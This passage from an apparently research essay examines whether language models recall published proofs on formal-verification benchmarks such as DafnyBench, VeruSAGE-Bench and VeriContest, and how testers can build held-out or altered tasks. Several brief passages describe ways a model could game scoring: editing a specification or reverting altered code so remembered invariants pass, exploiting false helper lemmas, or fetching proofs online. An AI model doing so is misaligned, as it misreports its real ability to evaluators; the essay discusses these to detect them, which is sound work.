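The NRKernel results suggest a different explanation: both models seem to struggle with large operating system files whether or not the proofs are public. NRKernel's code was public, yet o4-mini solved only 14% of its tasks and GPT-5 only 39%, which is below GPT-5's score on Atmosphere. Both models' averages are higher because the benchmark also includes small libraries. For example, o4-mini solved 48% of the tasks from a data-replication library whose files average about 100 lines. The score for o4-mini is still 5 points lower on Atmosphere than on NRKernel, but it solved so few tasks that the difference could be chance.

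The choice of agent also affects the gap between a model's score on Atmosphere and its overall score, even though it doesn't change what the model remembers. Yang and colleagues ran the same models in their own agent, which gives advice about Verus and makes the model work in small steps. With that agent, o4-mini's gap shrank from 8 points to 4 (37% on Atmosphere against 41% overall), while GPT-5's grew from 7 points to 11. Sonnet 4.5 had scored slightly above its overall average on Atmosphere, but with this agent it scored 5 points below (62% against 67%). A difference of a few points in either direction is therefore weak evidence about what a model remembers.

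The models did no worse on Atmosphere than overall in the version of the benchmark without helper lemmas, where remembered proofs should help most. Opus 4.5 proved 96% of the Atmosphere tasks, 84% of the NRKernel tasks and 87% overall, while Sonnet 4.5 proved 58%, 44% and 57%. This is only modest support for the view that recall added little, because this version has just 71 Atmosphere tasks and the same doubts about difficulty apply.

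### How unseen Atmosphere was

Yang and colleagues argue that Atmosphere was definitely not in any model's training data, because its code was not online until November 2025. The dates support this for the finished kernel. The newest model in the original study, Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Opus 4.5, which the team added later, came out in November, but its training data must have ended before then.

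However, parts of the project had appeared earlier. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper about an early prototype, includes a function that adds a page of memory to a linked list. Its loop has several invariants. One bounds the counter, another relates the length of the list to the counter, and a third states that every new pointer refers to the right place in the page. Verus's publication list also has a link labelled "code" beside this paper, so more of the prototype may have been public well before Sonnet 4.5's training ended.

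Having memorized the prototype would probably help a model only a little on the 157 tasks. The 2025 paper describes three versions of the kernel, each a fresh start, though the third reused about half of the second's code. Judging by the development dates it gives, work on the third version can't have begun until 2024, after the workshop paper. The proofs also shrank from 7.5 lines per line of code in the prototype to 3.3 in the later kernel. Some functions could still have stayed nearly the same.

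The 2025 paper is a smaller concern because it prints specifications but only a few short fragments of proof, such as the two lines showing that adding a container (a group of processes) keeps the container tree in order. It links to NRKernel's proofs on GitHub but not to Atmosphere's. The conference took place in October 2025, after Sonnet 4.5's release.

If the prototype contained usable proofs for 20 of the 157 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 solved all 20 by remembering them, the model would still have solved about 110 of the other 137, or 80%. An early leak of this size would barely change the result. To check for leaked proofs, a tester could compare each of the 157 functions with the earlier code and recompute the score without any that match.

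Agents could also have looked up the proofs. The containers that Yang and colleagues used kept the project's proofs off the disk, but if the agents had web access, a later run could have found Atmosphere on GitHub after its release. This is a reason to trust the original results slightly more than those for Opus 4.5. A tester can check whether this happened by searching the logs for web requests.

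### Proofs that nobody had written

Some of Atmosphere's proofs were unfinished when the team received the code, which allowed a stricter test. A proof that nobody has written can't be in the model's training data, and the model can't find it on disk or online. Completing such a proof is therefore the clearest evidence against verbatim recall, because the tester doesn't have to establish when a repository became public or whether an early copy leaked.

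Yang and colleagues began with a file of 13 lemmas, 10 of which had no proof. Sonnet 4.5 produced a fully verified version in 12 minutes for $11. It also reported that five lemmas needed changes to their specifications, and human experts agreed about all five.

One of these lemmas stated that if you remove the first element of a non-empty sequence, the rest never contains that value. After several failed proofs, the model found the counterexample [1, 1], which still contains 1 after its first element is removed. The model then added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates, which makes the statement true. No valid proof of the original statement could exist, so the model can't have recalled one. But changing the specification would count as cheating in an ordinary hint-removal task, so these five lemmas test a slightly different skill.

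The 157 ordinary tasks could also contain false lemmas. Verus accepts their helper lemmas without checking them, so a model could use a false one to prove anything, which would make the held-out score too high. A tester could look for false lemmas by calling the helper lemmas in each file and seeing whether Verus then accepts `assert(false)`.

The team also found 25 functions elsewhere in the kernel with complete specifications but incomplete proofs. Eight had no proof at all. The human developers had written substantial proofs for the other 17, but had used `assume` once or twice to skip a step they hadn't proved yet. Sonnet 4.5 completed 23 of the 25, taking 13.5 minutes and $8.45 on average.

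That result depended heavily on the humans' partial proofs. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 17 with them, but only 6 when the team removed them and made it start from scratch. On those 6, having the partial proof still cut the average time from 7.3 minutes to 4.7.

| Functions | Starting point | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 with no human proof | From scratch | 7 |
| 17 partly proved | With the partial human proof | 16 |
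| The same 17 | From scratch | 6 |

In attempts made from scratch, Sonnet 4.5 completed 13 of the 25 functions (52%), compared with 83% of the finished Atmosphere tasks. Recall of the original proofs can't explain this gap, because neither group had been published. The most likely reason is that developers tend to leave the hardest proofs until last. Success rates on two groups of functions from the same kernel can therefore differ by about 30 points because of difficulty, several times the difference that a held-out comparison usually has to detect.

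The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much recall could help. Seeing most of a human proof raised Sonnet 4.5's success from 6 to 16 out of 17. A model that remembered as much of a proof from training might improve by a similar amount on tasks this hard. The improvement would probably be smaller, because what a model remembers from training is usually less complete and less accurate than text in the prompt. Still, the result counts against the idea that strong models can't benefit from recall because they no longer need it.

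The samples are small, so the success rates are uncertain. The 95% interval is about 33% to 70% for 13 successes out of 25, and about 17% to 59% for 6 out of 17. All the results also come from one model and one project. Large samples are hard to get because developers normally finish their proofs before they publish, and a proof may be unfinished because the specification is wrong, as it was for half of the 10 lemmas.

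Even if nobody had written a proof before the test, a model could have adapted one it remembered from somewhere else. The false lemma is a basic claim about sequences, and Verus's standard library includes lemmas about similar properties. In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues list about 700 lines of unproved assumptions, including the fact that removing an element from a sequence with no duplicates leaves no duplicates. Most programmers would expect a library to prove something like that, so Sonnet 4.5 might have remembered a proof of a nearly identical fact and changed a few names. This is less plausible for functions that refer to Atmosphere's own data structures, because a proof from another project would need much more than renaming to fit them.

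### When a held-out set expires

Atmosphere is now on GitHub under a permissive licence, so training data collected after its release may include its proofs. The results for Sonnet 4.5 remain valid because its training ended before the release. Testing newer models requires code that is still private or was published after their training cutoffs.

An expired set is still useful because a tester can compare, on the same tasks, models trained before and after it became public. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 2 points higher on Atmosphere than on the other projects. If a later model scored 12 points higher, the extra 10 points could not come from Atmosphere being easier, since that would have helped Sonnet 4.5 too. The later model might just be better at kernel code, so the tester would also need to try it on a new private kernel. The strongest models have little room to show such a gain on VeruSAGE-Bench,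 because Opus 4.5 failed only about 11 of the 157 tasks.

For Dafny, a tester could build a held-out set from files published after a model's cutoff. There should be plenty of candidates because the number of Dafny files on GitHub has grown quickly. The relevant date is when a proof became public, not when someone wrote it. Atmosphere's development history, for example, goes back to April 2023, more than two years before the finished code came out.

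A recent date on a repository does not show that its proofs are new, because students upload solutions to the same exercises every year. A file from 2026 may contain a proof that has been online since 2019. The tester would have to search older collections for the annotations and discard close matches, including versions with renamed variables. Some recent files may also contain annotations that a language model wrote. If the tested model belongs to the same family, it might produce similar text because the two models have similar writing patterns, even if the file was not in its training data. This would look like recall in a comparison of wording.

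The tester should then treat the new files exactly as Loughridge and colleagues treated the old ones, using one version of Dafny for both groups and deleting the same kinds of annotation. After excluding programs that verify without annotations, the tester should match the remaining programs across the two groups by length and by how many annotations they need. Ideally, the tester would also run an older model whose training ended before either group became public. Any gap between its scores on the two groups would estimate d, although a weak model can do disproportionately badly on long files, as o4-mini's results show.

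## Altering public programs so that the old annotations fail

Held-out programs can differ from public ones in difficulty as well as in exposure during training. A tester can avoid most of this problem by comparing each public program with a slightly altered copy. The change should make the published annotations fail, but the altered program should still need a similar proof. A model that relies on remembering the published proof should then do worse on the copy, and may repeat the old annotations, which no longer work.

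### An altered version of Sum

Sum's original loop runs while i < n and increases i before adding it to s. The altered loop runs while i ≤ n and adds i before increasing it:

```
s := 0;
var i := 0;
while i <= n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n + 1        // was i <= n
  invariant s == i * (i - 1) / 2   // was i * (i + 1) / 2
{
  s := s + i;
  i := i + 1;
}
```

The method still adds up the numbers from 1 to n, because the extra first iteration only adds 0. The specification therefore stays the same.

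The old invariants are true at loop entry, when i and s are both 0. After one iteration, i = 1 and s = 0, but the old formula i(i + 1)/2 gives 1. The old bound i ≤ n also fails, because the last iteration raises i to n + 1. Dafny would report that it can't prove the loop maintains either invariant.

The new invariants work. Each iteration adds i to s, so s becomes i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2, which is the new formula with i + 1 in place of i. When the loop stops, i > n and i ≤ n + 1, so i = n + 1 and s = (n + 1)n/2.

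A model reciting the published proof would write `0 <= i <= n` and `s == i * (i + 1) / 2`. Those exact lines are better evidence of recall than a failure alone, since a model can fail in many ways. *When Names Disappear* (2025) uses the same kind of evidence to study whether models can predict a program's output. It changes the inputs and counts how often a model still gives the old input's output.

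For Sum, even the exact lines are ambiguous evidence of recall, because a model that had never seen the program could get the old formula by working backwards from the postcondition. Stronger evidence would be the model writing an unusual assertion from the original file that is false in the altered version.

A model might also change the loop back to its original form so that the remembered invariants verify. The tester therefore needs a checker like the one in *DafnyPro*, which compares the code in the answer with the code in the task. The tester should record first attempts separately, because a model that first recited the old invariants could still pass on its second attempt. Dafny's error messages would point to both invariants, and correcting them requires only changing a sign and adding "+ 1".

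### What different changes can detect

Larger changes defeat more kinds of recall, but they are also more likely to change the difficulty.

| Change | Example in Sum | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming or reordering | Call the counter `k` | Verbatim recall only |
| New constant or loop bound | The altered loop above | Also adapted recall that only renames or rewords |
| New specification | Add up cubes and promise s = (n(n + 1)/2)² | Also recall followed by a small correction |
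| Different algorithm, same specification | Count down from n to 1 | Most recall of the old loop's invariants |

Renaming a variable makes any old annotation that mentions it fail, but the prompt shows the new name, so a model can easily substitute it into a recalled annotation. Reordering independent lines is an even weaker test because the old annotations remain valid, and only the program text that might prompt recall changes.

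A new specification makes the old annotations fail only if it requires something that the old proof doesn't establish. Sum's postcondition already gives the exact value of s, so any other true postcondition about the result follows from the old invariants. The tester would have to change the loop body too, as in the version with cubes.

If the loop counts down instead of up, the specification stays the same but the invariant becomes s = n(n + 1)/2 − i(i + 1)/2, the full total minus the part the loop has yet to add. A model can't get this invariant from the old proof by renaming, although it could reuse the old formula as part of the new one.

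Renaming a program's identifiers while also changing its logic can hide recall. *When Names Disappear* obscured the names in its programs, and models then gave the old outputs much less often, and in many cases never. This suggests that names help models retrieve what they have memorized. To detect recall of the old annotations, a tester should therefore change the logic but keep the names.

A small effect from renaming alone doesn't rule out recall. In bug fixing, *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) found that renaming generally lowered success only when combined with structural changes, such as turning a chain of else-if branches into nested ones.

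### Running the test in pairs

After altering a program, the tester should run the verifier on it with the old annotations, updated to match any renamed variables. If the program verifies, a model could pass by reciting the old proof, so the task can't show whether the model recalled the proof or worked it out.

Changing a program doesn't always make its old annotations fail. One example is a C program that Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) use in *RE-IMAGINE*, a system for altering reasoning benchmarks. The program starts with x = 1 and y = 0. While y < 100000, it adds y to x and then increases y by 1, and x ≥ y must hold at the end. A valid invariant is "either x = 1 and y = 0, or x ≥ y ≥ 1". It doesn't mention 100000, so it would still work if the tester changed that number.

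The tester must also confirm that the altered program has a proof. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a program starts x at 0, adds 1 to it while x < 100, and then asserts that x = 100. If x starts at 101 instead, the loop never runs and the assertion is false, so no invariant can prove it.

Running an altered program on sample inputs can reveal a false specification with little effort. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about whole code repositories, alters public code to invalidate memorized answers and then runs it to find the correct ones. In a hint-removal task, running the code can't supply an invariant, so someone has to write a proof that verifies. The tester should also check that the altered program fails to verify without that proof.

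Existing altered versions of DafnyBench programs don't meet these conditions. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) describes 2,657 versions made by changing operators in the benchmark's verified programs. The changes are deliberate bugs for a model to find and repair, so most of these versions presumably have no valid proof until they are repaired.

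The model should attempt the original and altered versions of a program in separate sessions with the same prompt and limits. The tester should compare each altered program only with its own original. When Xu and colleagues altered a set of Python problems, those with text strings to change were harder than the others even in their original form, so comparing their altered versions with the whole benchmark would have exaggerated the drop in performance.

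Finally, the tester runs an exact McNemar test on the tasks that the model solves in only one version. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the model solves 15 only in the original version and 5 only in the altered one, so its score falls by 10 points. If the change made no difference, those 20 results would split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If the counts were 40 and 30, the score would also fall by 10 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time.

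A model's overall score can rise even when it fails on some altered programs whose originals it solved. In a study of chip design, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) asked models to write formal statements of how small circuits behave. After Aditi renamed the identifiers, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's correct answers rose from 159 to 188 out of 295. The model got 60 new answers right but 31 wrong that had been right before. Aditi removed randomness from the models' output. A tester who can't do that should run the originals twice to see how many results change by chance.

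### Altered loop-invariant problems in C

Xu and colleagues also altered 250 C tasks, each with a loop and an assertion that must hold after it. The models had to write the loop invariants, and they passed if Frama-C, a verification tool for C, could verify them. (A summary table in the paper lists the output as a yes-or-no answer, but the prompt and the scoring rule both call for invariants.)

The team tested models from the Phi, Llama and GPT families, all released by 2024, on five kinds of alteration:

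- "Junk Hint" adds irrelevant variables with names such as `junk_0`, which the loop keeps changing.
- "Junk No-Hint" does the same with ordinary names.
- "Read Original" makes the new variables depend on the program's own variables.
- "Write Original" adds to the program's own variables an expression that always equals zero.
- "X-Original" combines "Read Original" and "Write Original".

In the paper's charts, smaller models did worse when the program contained variables labelled as junk, and worse still when those variables had ordinary names. "X-Original" significantly reduced every model's success rate.

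Xu and colleagues take the drops in performance across their benchmarks as a sign that models rely partly on recall. The loop results support this only weakly, because the team kept only tasks whose original invariant Frama-C could still verify after every alteration, so a model that recognized the program and reproduced the old invariant would have passed. Performance on these tasks may have dropped because the added clutter kept models from recognizing the program, or because it made the reasoning harder.

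The team avoided stronger changes because such changes can leave a program with no valid invariant. If the old proof stays valid, the altered task is sure to have a solution, but a model can also pass by reciting that proof. A recited proof fails on the altered Sum, but someone has to find a new proof to show that the task has a solution.

Xu and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is closer to changing a constant in a program. They replaced the numbers but kept the solution steps, so the old answers were generally wrong. Accuracy fell by around 10% for nearly all the models. Some of that drop could come from harder arithmetic or from faulty problems, which made up about 3% of the sample the team checked by hand.

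### Obfuscated Verus programs

No published study appears to have run the full paired test on DafnyBench or on Verus tasks. The closest is Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExVerus*, which describes a system that repairs Verus proofs with the help of counterexamples. To address concerns about memorization, the team made 266 obfuscated tasks from the programs and proofs in Verus-Bench. The changes include renaming, unused variables, code that has no effect and rearranged control flow. ExVerus solved these shares of the tasks:

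| Model | Original tasks | Obfuscated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| o4-mini | 74.7% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71.9% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 51.4% | 41.0% |

Four of the five models did better on the obfuscated tasks, which is some evidence that they don't depend on the exact published text. It is only weak evidence against the models recalling the old invariants and adapting them, because the changes preserve what the programs do. The old invariants should mostly still work once a model has replaced the names.

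The comparison also isn't paired. The 266 tasks come from 146 usable programs, so some programs must appear more than once, and others may not appear at all. Obfuscation is unlikely to make a proof easier, so DeepSeek-V3.1's gain of almost 10 points suggests that the obfuscated set contains more versions of the easy programs. That could hide a drop in score caused by the model no longer being able to recall the old annotations.

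GPT-4o's score seems to have dropped more because the altered tasks were harder than because it had memorized the originals. It solved 50.0% of the tasks with renamed identifiers, close to its score on the originals, but only 26.1% of those with inserted dead code. If it had been relying on verbatim recall, renaming should have lowered its score sharply. The groups contain different programs, so the comparison is rough.

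### Mutated invariants as training data

In another Dafny study, *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) also use mutation (small automatic changes), but to create training data. They start from 1,600 verified programs in a synthetic dataset and change the invariants, leaving the code alone. One of their 26 kinds of change turns `<=` into `<` in an upper bound. When a changed invariant makes the proof fail, they combine it with Dafny's error message and the correct invariant to form a training example. The model learns from these examples to repair faulty invariants. The full training set also includes examples with the invariant missing.

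The test used 472 DafnyBench programs that need their loop invariants, with the code unaltered. Training raised the single-attempt success rate of the small model Gemma-4-E4B from 8.1% to 50.8% and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 9.3% to 53.6%.

King and Koutavas argue that memorization doesn't explain these results because the untrained models did so poorly. They also found no near-copies of the test programs in their training data. The lack of near-copies rules out one source of recall, but the poor scores are less convincing evidence. With its "thinking" mode on, untrained Gemma solved 26.7% on a single attempt and 42.8% with up to five attempts per method, so its 8.1% score underestimates what it could already do. Training might also have made existing memories easier to use, and tests on unaltered programs can't show whether it did.

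These models would be interesting to test on altered programs because they were trained to fix almost correct invariants, which is what a model that remembered the old Sum proof would have to do.

### Separating recall from the cost of the change

A drop in accuracy on altered programs may show only that the model is brittle. When Aditi added redundant parentheses to the circuit descriptions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 58.6%. The correct answers had not changed, so a memorized answer would still have passed. Aditi makes no claim about the cause.

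Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ALIAS*. They asked models to write specifications in TLA⁺, a language for describing how systems behave over time, before and after renaming the identifiers. On 90 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 10.4 points, from 31.8% to 21.3%. Most of the drop came from the grading, which required exact names that the prompt often left out. When the team graded the same answers by behaviour, the score fell by only 3.1 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Hint-removal tasks largely avoid this problem because the prompt contains the program's names.

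The team then trained two copies of an open Qwen model on different halves of the tasks, so that only one copy had seen each task. Renaming lowered success by 4.9 points on unseen tasks, which the model could not have recalled. The drop was 3.3 points larger on seen tasks, but this difference could be chance. In Gemma, a second model family, renaming lowered success by 1.3 points on unseen tasks. The drop was 3.6 points larger on seen tasks, though this difference could also be chance.

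Testers can't control what a commercial model saw in training, but they can alter held-out programs in the same way as public ones. Then

> recall effect ≈ drop on public programs − drop on held-out programs.

If a model lost 10 points on altered public programs and 6 on altered held-out ones, recall would account for about 4 of the 10 points. This assumes that the alterations make both groups harder by similar amounts, though the groups needn't be equally difficult to begin with.

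This estimate will be too low if the model can recall an old proof and adapt it to the changed program. In Bisharat and colleagues' experiment, having seen a task raised the Qwen model's success by 7.6 points when the names were unchanged and by 4.2 points when they were replaced. An old proof can also remain useful after a loop bound changes. In the altered Sum, replacing i with i − 1 in the old formula gives the new one.

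The altered program may also be public already. Loops that run while i ≤ n are common, so a model may have seen this version of Sum with its correct invariants. The tester should search for the new annotations as well as the old ones before counting a pass as evidence of reasoning.

The 472 programs that King and Koutavas selected would be a good starting point for a test on DafnyBench. If a model solved only one version, original or altered, in 20% of the pairs, the 95% interval for the drop in its success rate would extend about 4 percentage points either way. The test could detect heavy dependence on the old annotations, but it could miss an effect of a few points. Subtracting the drop on held-out programs would widen the interval further.

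## Writing new tasks and keeping their proofs from the model

A model can sometimes adapt a public proof to an altered program. Builders of new benchmarks can reduce this risk by asking for proofs that nobody has published. They must then keep those proofs away from the model during the test and out of the training data of later models.

### New proofs for known problems

Well-known programming problems are a convenient source of new tasks because most have no published Dafny or Verus proof. VeriContest, the set of 1,006 Verus tasks with very little text overlap, takes its problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. Xie and colleagues wrote the specifications, code and proofs for 91 problems by hand. A GPT-5.3-Codex coding agent then drafted the other 915, using the first 91 as examples and popular community solutions as a guide to the code.

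The proofs were too new for the first models tested to have memorized them. The models could still have used adapted recall, because some of the problems need only a standard algorithm such as binary search, whose invariants are public in Dafny and other languages. The solutions may be familiar too. GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code for 97.5% of the problems from their descriptions alone, which could reflect skill, memory or both.

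Checking takes most of the effort. At least two experts reviewed each drafted problem, taking about seven minutes per problem. Together, the reviewers and automatic tests found faults in 132 specifications, or 13% of the total. One faulty specification, for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. The team also discarded 354 of the 1,360 problems it attempted because neither the agent nor the experts could finish the proof in the time allowed. The benchmark therefore favours problems that an AI agent can prove with some help.

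Breen and colleagues built LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of 250 programming-contest problems with new Dafny specifications. The model must write both the code and the proof. They published the problem statements, specifications and testing software, with no reference proofs for a later model to memorize. Without such proofs, nobody can be sure every task has a solution. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of the tasks in one attempt, and the AxDafny system solved 56.4%.

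Letting the model write the code also changes what the score measures, since the model can choose a slow algorithm that is easy to prove correct. AxDafny verified 75 of the 100 easy problems, but only 32 of those programs passed the original contest's tests after translation to Python. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, partly because Dafny generates slow Python.

TACoDafny, an automated system for turning problem descriptions into Dafny benchmarks, could make creating new tasks much less work. In a first trial, it produced 76 programs from the first 200 LeetCode problems. Those problems are widely known, so models may have seen many solutions to them in other languages. Its developers also suggest using the output as training data, but a program can't fairly test a model that was trained on it.

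### Why a low score on new tasks doesn't prove recall on old ones

When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the code and specification for each VeriContest problem, it proved 13.82% of them in a single attempt (13.95% in an earlier version with 946 problems). Its first-attempt rate on DafnyBench was about 54% overall and 38% on the tasks that need annotations. Recall of DafnyBench could explain some of this gap, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to say how much.

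VeriContest's proofs are far longer, averaging 158 lines, while the deleted annotations in a DafnyBench program average 261 characters. Verus text is also rarer than Dafny text, and the errors suggest that this matters. GPT-5.5 changed the code or the specification in 36% of its failures, and a larger share had syntax errors. So at most 28% of the failures were well-formed proofs of the original program that Verus couldn't verify.

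Another reason not to read too much into the 13.82% score is that it measures only what GPT-5.5 can do in one unaided attempt. Such models can do much more with feedback. An agent running on an earlier OpenAI model drafted most of the benchmark's reference proofs, with the help of worked examples, error messages and sometimes a human expert.

On a sample of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues also compared independent attempts with repairs based on Verus's error messages, a control that the DafnyBench results lack. GPT-5.5's success rose from 10.5% to 20.5% over ten independent attempts, but reached 48.5% after ten rounds of repair. On these new proofs, feedback helped much more than extra attempts did. The same may be true of the later attempts on DafnyBench, although a model has more to gain from extra attempts when it partly remembers the proof.

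### How a newer model solved VeriContest

The low scores were out of date within months. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

No Lean proofs of these theorems existed, so the model could not have recalled one. But VeriContest's Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, and Opus 5.5 is newer than that. Serbanuta and colleagues accept that the model might have remembered an invariant from a Verus proof, but argue this would be "a hint at most", because the model still had to build a Lean proof around it.

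In one of their examples, Opus 5.5 had to prove correct a function that reverses the digits of a number. Its Lean proof used an invariant stating that continuing from the current state produces the expected answer. The Verus proof has essentially the same invariant, plus one bound that the Lean proof didn't need. Serbanuta and colleagues conclude that the model had never seen the Verus proof and so found the invariant by itself. The agent couldn't look up that proof during the run, but the model could have seen it in training. The invariant is also a natural one, so the match, like a match on Sum's invariants, doesn't show whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

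GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, proved none of ten sample theorems at its two lowest reasoning effort settings and eight at each of its two highest. This is some evidence against simple recitation, because a model that only had to repeat a memorized proof should gain less from extra reasoning. However, translating a remembered Verus proof into Lean would also take reasoning, so the model may still have adapted proofs it remembered.

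The team also gave Opus 5.5 the Verus versions of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49 of them within ten attempts and 18 (36%) on the first. GPT-5.5's first-attempt rate on the whole benchmark was much lower, at 13.82%, even though these 50 problems should be among the hardest. Opus 5.5, the newer model, may be better at proofs, or it may have seen the published answers. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

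### Proof goals that verifiers generate

A builder can also start from public programs and ask for a kind of proof that nobody saves. The Why3 benchmark in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* does this with the logical goals a verifier generates from an annotated program. Its builders made the goals harder by deleting assertions, lemmas and the lines that apply those lemmas. They then translated the goals into Lean and two similar systems, Isabelle and Rocq, and chose 600 from more than 7,500.

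Verifiers rarely save such goals, and nobody had proved most of the harder versions, so the team considers contamination very unlikely. The team adds that even when Why3 proves a goal, it records only which prover succeeded, not the details of the proof.

These are good arguments against verbatim recall, but they don't fully rule out adapted recall, because the original programs and annotations are public. Suppose the goal is to prove C from A, and the original file contained the deleted line `assert B`. A model that recognized the program could recall B as an intermediate step instead of working it out, though it would still have to prove B from A and C from B. The program would be harder to recognize than in DafnyBench because the goals are long, machine-generated formulas, but they can still contain names from the original project.

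In the team's tests, the best model solved 2.08% of the goals in one attempt and 11.5% in eight, so few passes could have come from recall. Those models are now old, and if a current model scored 80%, it would matter more whether it had recalled the proofs.

Building the benchmark took about 800 hand-written translation rules for each of the three systems, and the team warns that a bug anywhere in the process could make some goals impossible to prove. The score also measures a different skill, because the team did not delete loop invariants and so a model never has to find one.

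### What the task file leaves in view

Even when a task is new to the model, its prompt can reveal much of the proof. In the Fibonacci task from the Verus tutorial, for example, the main idea is that the sequence never decreases. If the prompt states that fact as a lemma, the model still has to prove and use it but doesn't have to work out that the proof needs it.

When Yang and colleagues deleted the helper lemmas from 460 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell by 14 percentage points and Opus 4.5's by 5. Each task without lemmas took Opus 4.5 an average of 31 minutes and cost an average of $52, compared with about 15 minutes and $14 per task on the ordinary version of the whole benchmark.

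The effect was largest on the Kubernetes controller, where the human proofs use long chains of lemmas. Opus 4.5 proved 83% of that project's ordinary tasks but only 41% of the tasks without lemmas, at $96 per task.

These drops measure how much the models rely on the structure of the human proof when they can see it, not how much they remember. Deleting the lemmas changes the prompt but not the model's training, so a model that remembered the project could restore them from memory and might barely be affected. A model that had never seen the project would probably do worse, because it would have to divide up the proof itself.

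To check for recall, a tester would have to compare the drop on public projects with the drop on unseen projects of similar difficulty. A smaller drop on the public projects would suggest that the model was recalling the missing lemmas.

The version without lemmas is a better test of planning, but it is harder to build. Some lemmas rest on assumptions that Verus can't prove, and deleting one of these lemmas makes a task impossible. Yang and colleagues tried to keep them all but warn that they may have missed some.

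### Preventing lookup during the test

Yang and colleagues kept the project's proofs out of the agent's container, but their agents could run any command-line tool. If the container had internet access, an agent could download a public project along with its proofs. A builder should therefore also cut the connection or restrict it to the model.

A model can also get help from the proofs of other tasks. In their main run, Serbanuta and colleagues let agents consult proofs already accepted for other theorems. In a second run, they hid all other proofs from the agents working on each theorem. GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 tried those it failed to prove. The two models again proved all 1,325 theorems, so they didn't need the other proofs.

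Hints are harder to judge, because good advice may come from the test programs. An expert supplied the eight hints that added 9.97 points, or about 78 programs, to *DafnyPro*'s DafnyBench score, and all eight describe general techniques. One is to use a special termination argument for recursive methods that treat negative and positive inputs differently. Another is to use looser invariants for boundary cases such as n = 0.

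One hint is more closely tied to a particular answer. It recommends adding `assert a[..a.Length] == a[..]` after certain loops, which is the array assertion from the earlier DafnyPro example with its sides reversed. The paper's appendix shows that a language model can produce this hint, almost word for word, by comparing a failed proof of that program with the original annotations, which include the assertion. If that program is in the test set, the model can look up the missing line in the hint instead of working it out, though the hint is ordinary advice for other programs that use arrays.

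Eight general hints can't contain the proofs of 78 different programs, so most of the gain probably comes from the techniques the hints teach. The same hints raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 33.6 points on HumanEval-Dafny, a separate set of translated Python exercises. A builder can remove the remaining doubt by writing hints only from programs outside the test set, or by not scoring any program that inspired a hint.

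### Separating test programs from fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Whoever selects those examples can exclude the test programs and anything closely related to them.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes VeruSyn, a system that produced 6.9 million verified programs for training. The training data also included Sonnet 4.5's successful attempts at tasks from three VeruSAGE-Bench projects, and VeruSyn's developers left those three projects out of the test. Leaving out whole projects is safer than leaving out only the tasks the model trained on, because functions in one project often share definitions and proof techniques.

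The VeruSyn team was less strict with Verus-Bench. VeruSyn's synthetic programs follow the online Verus tutorial chapter by chapter, and the paper labels 23 of the 150 Verus-Bench tasks as tutorial examples, but the team tested its model on all 150. With up to 600 outputs per task, the model solved 83% and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76%, a difference of about 10 tasks. Familiarity with the 23 tutorial tasks could therefore account for the whole lead, though nothing shows that it did. Reporting the score on the other 127 tasks would settle this.

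*DafnyPro* doesn't describe a split by repository for its fine-tuned models, so one file from a student's repository could be in the training data and another among the 197 test programs. The two files might share a lemma, or even most of a method.

Splitting programs by repository can still put the same homework exercise in both training and testing, because two students may each have a copy in their own repository. A tester should first group programs that are near-copies or come from the same repository, then assign each whole group to training or testing. The Why3 benchmark uses a similar split for half of its tasks, which come from 100 of the 224 projects in a public collection, with the other 124 left for training. The other half, based on C programs, has no such separation.

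### When to publish the answers

Publishing a benchmark's answers lets other researchers check it, but the answers could then end up in models' training data. Xie and colleagues encourage this by offering VeriContest as a source of training data. Transcripts of agents' attempts, such as the published VeruSAGE-Bench logs, carry the same risk. VeruSyn's developers turned their own runs of Sonnet 4.5 on 289 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks into 1,386 training examples and have made their training dataset public.

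A builder has three main ways to limit this:

| Policy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training on the tasks or proofs, as long as both stay secret | Outsiders can't check the specifications or repeat the test |
| Delayed release | Exposure for every model whose training ends before the release | Others can't check the results until then, and the protection later expires |
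| Regular renewal | Long-term dependence on tasks that models may have seen | Repeated expert work, and scores that are hard to compare across editions |

Keeping the tasks private protects them longest, but specification errors are a serious risk when nobody outside the team can look for them. Privacy is also hard to maintain when testing commercial models, because the tester has to send each task to the company, and a successful answer puts a working proof on the company's servers. The tester would need an agreement that the company won't keep the tasks and proofs or train on them.

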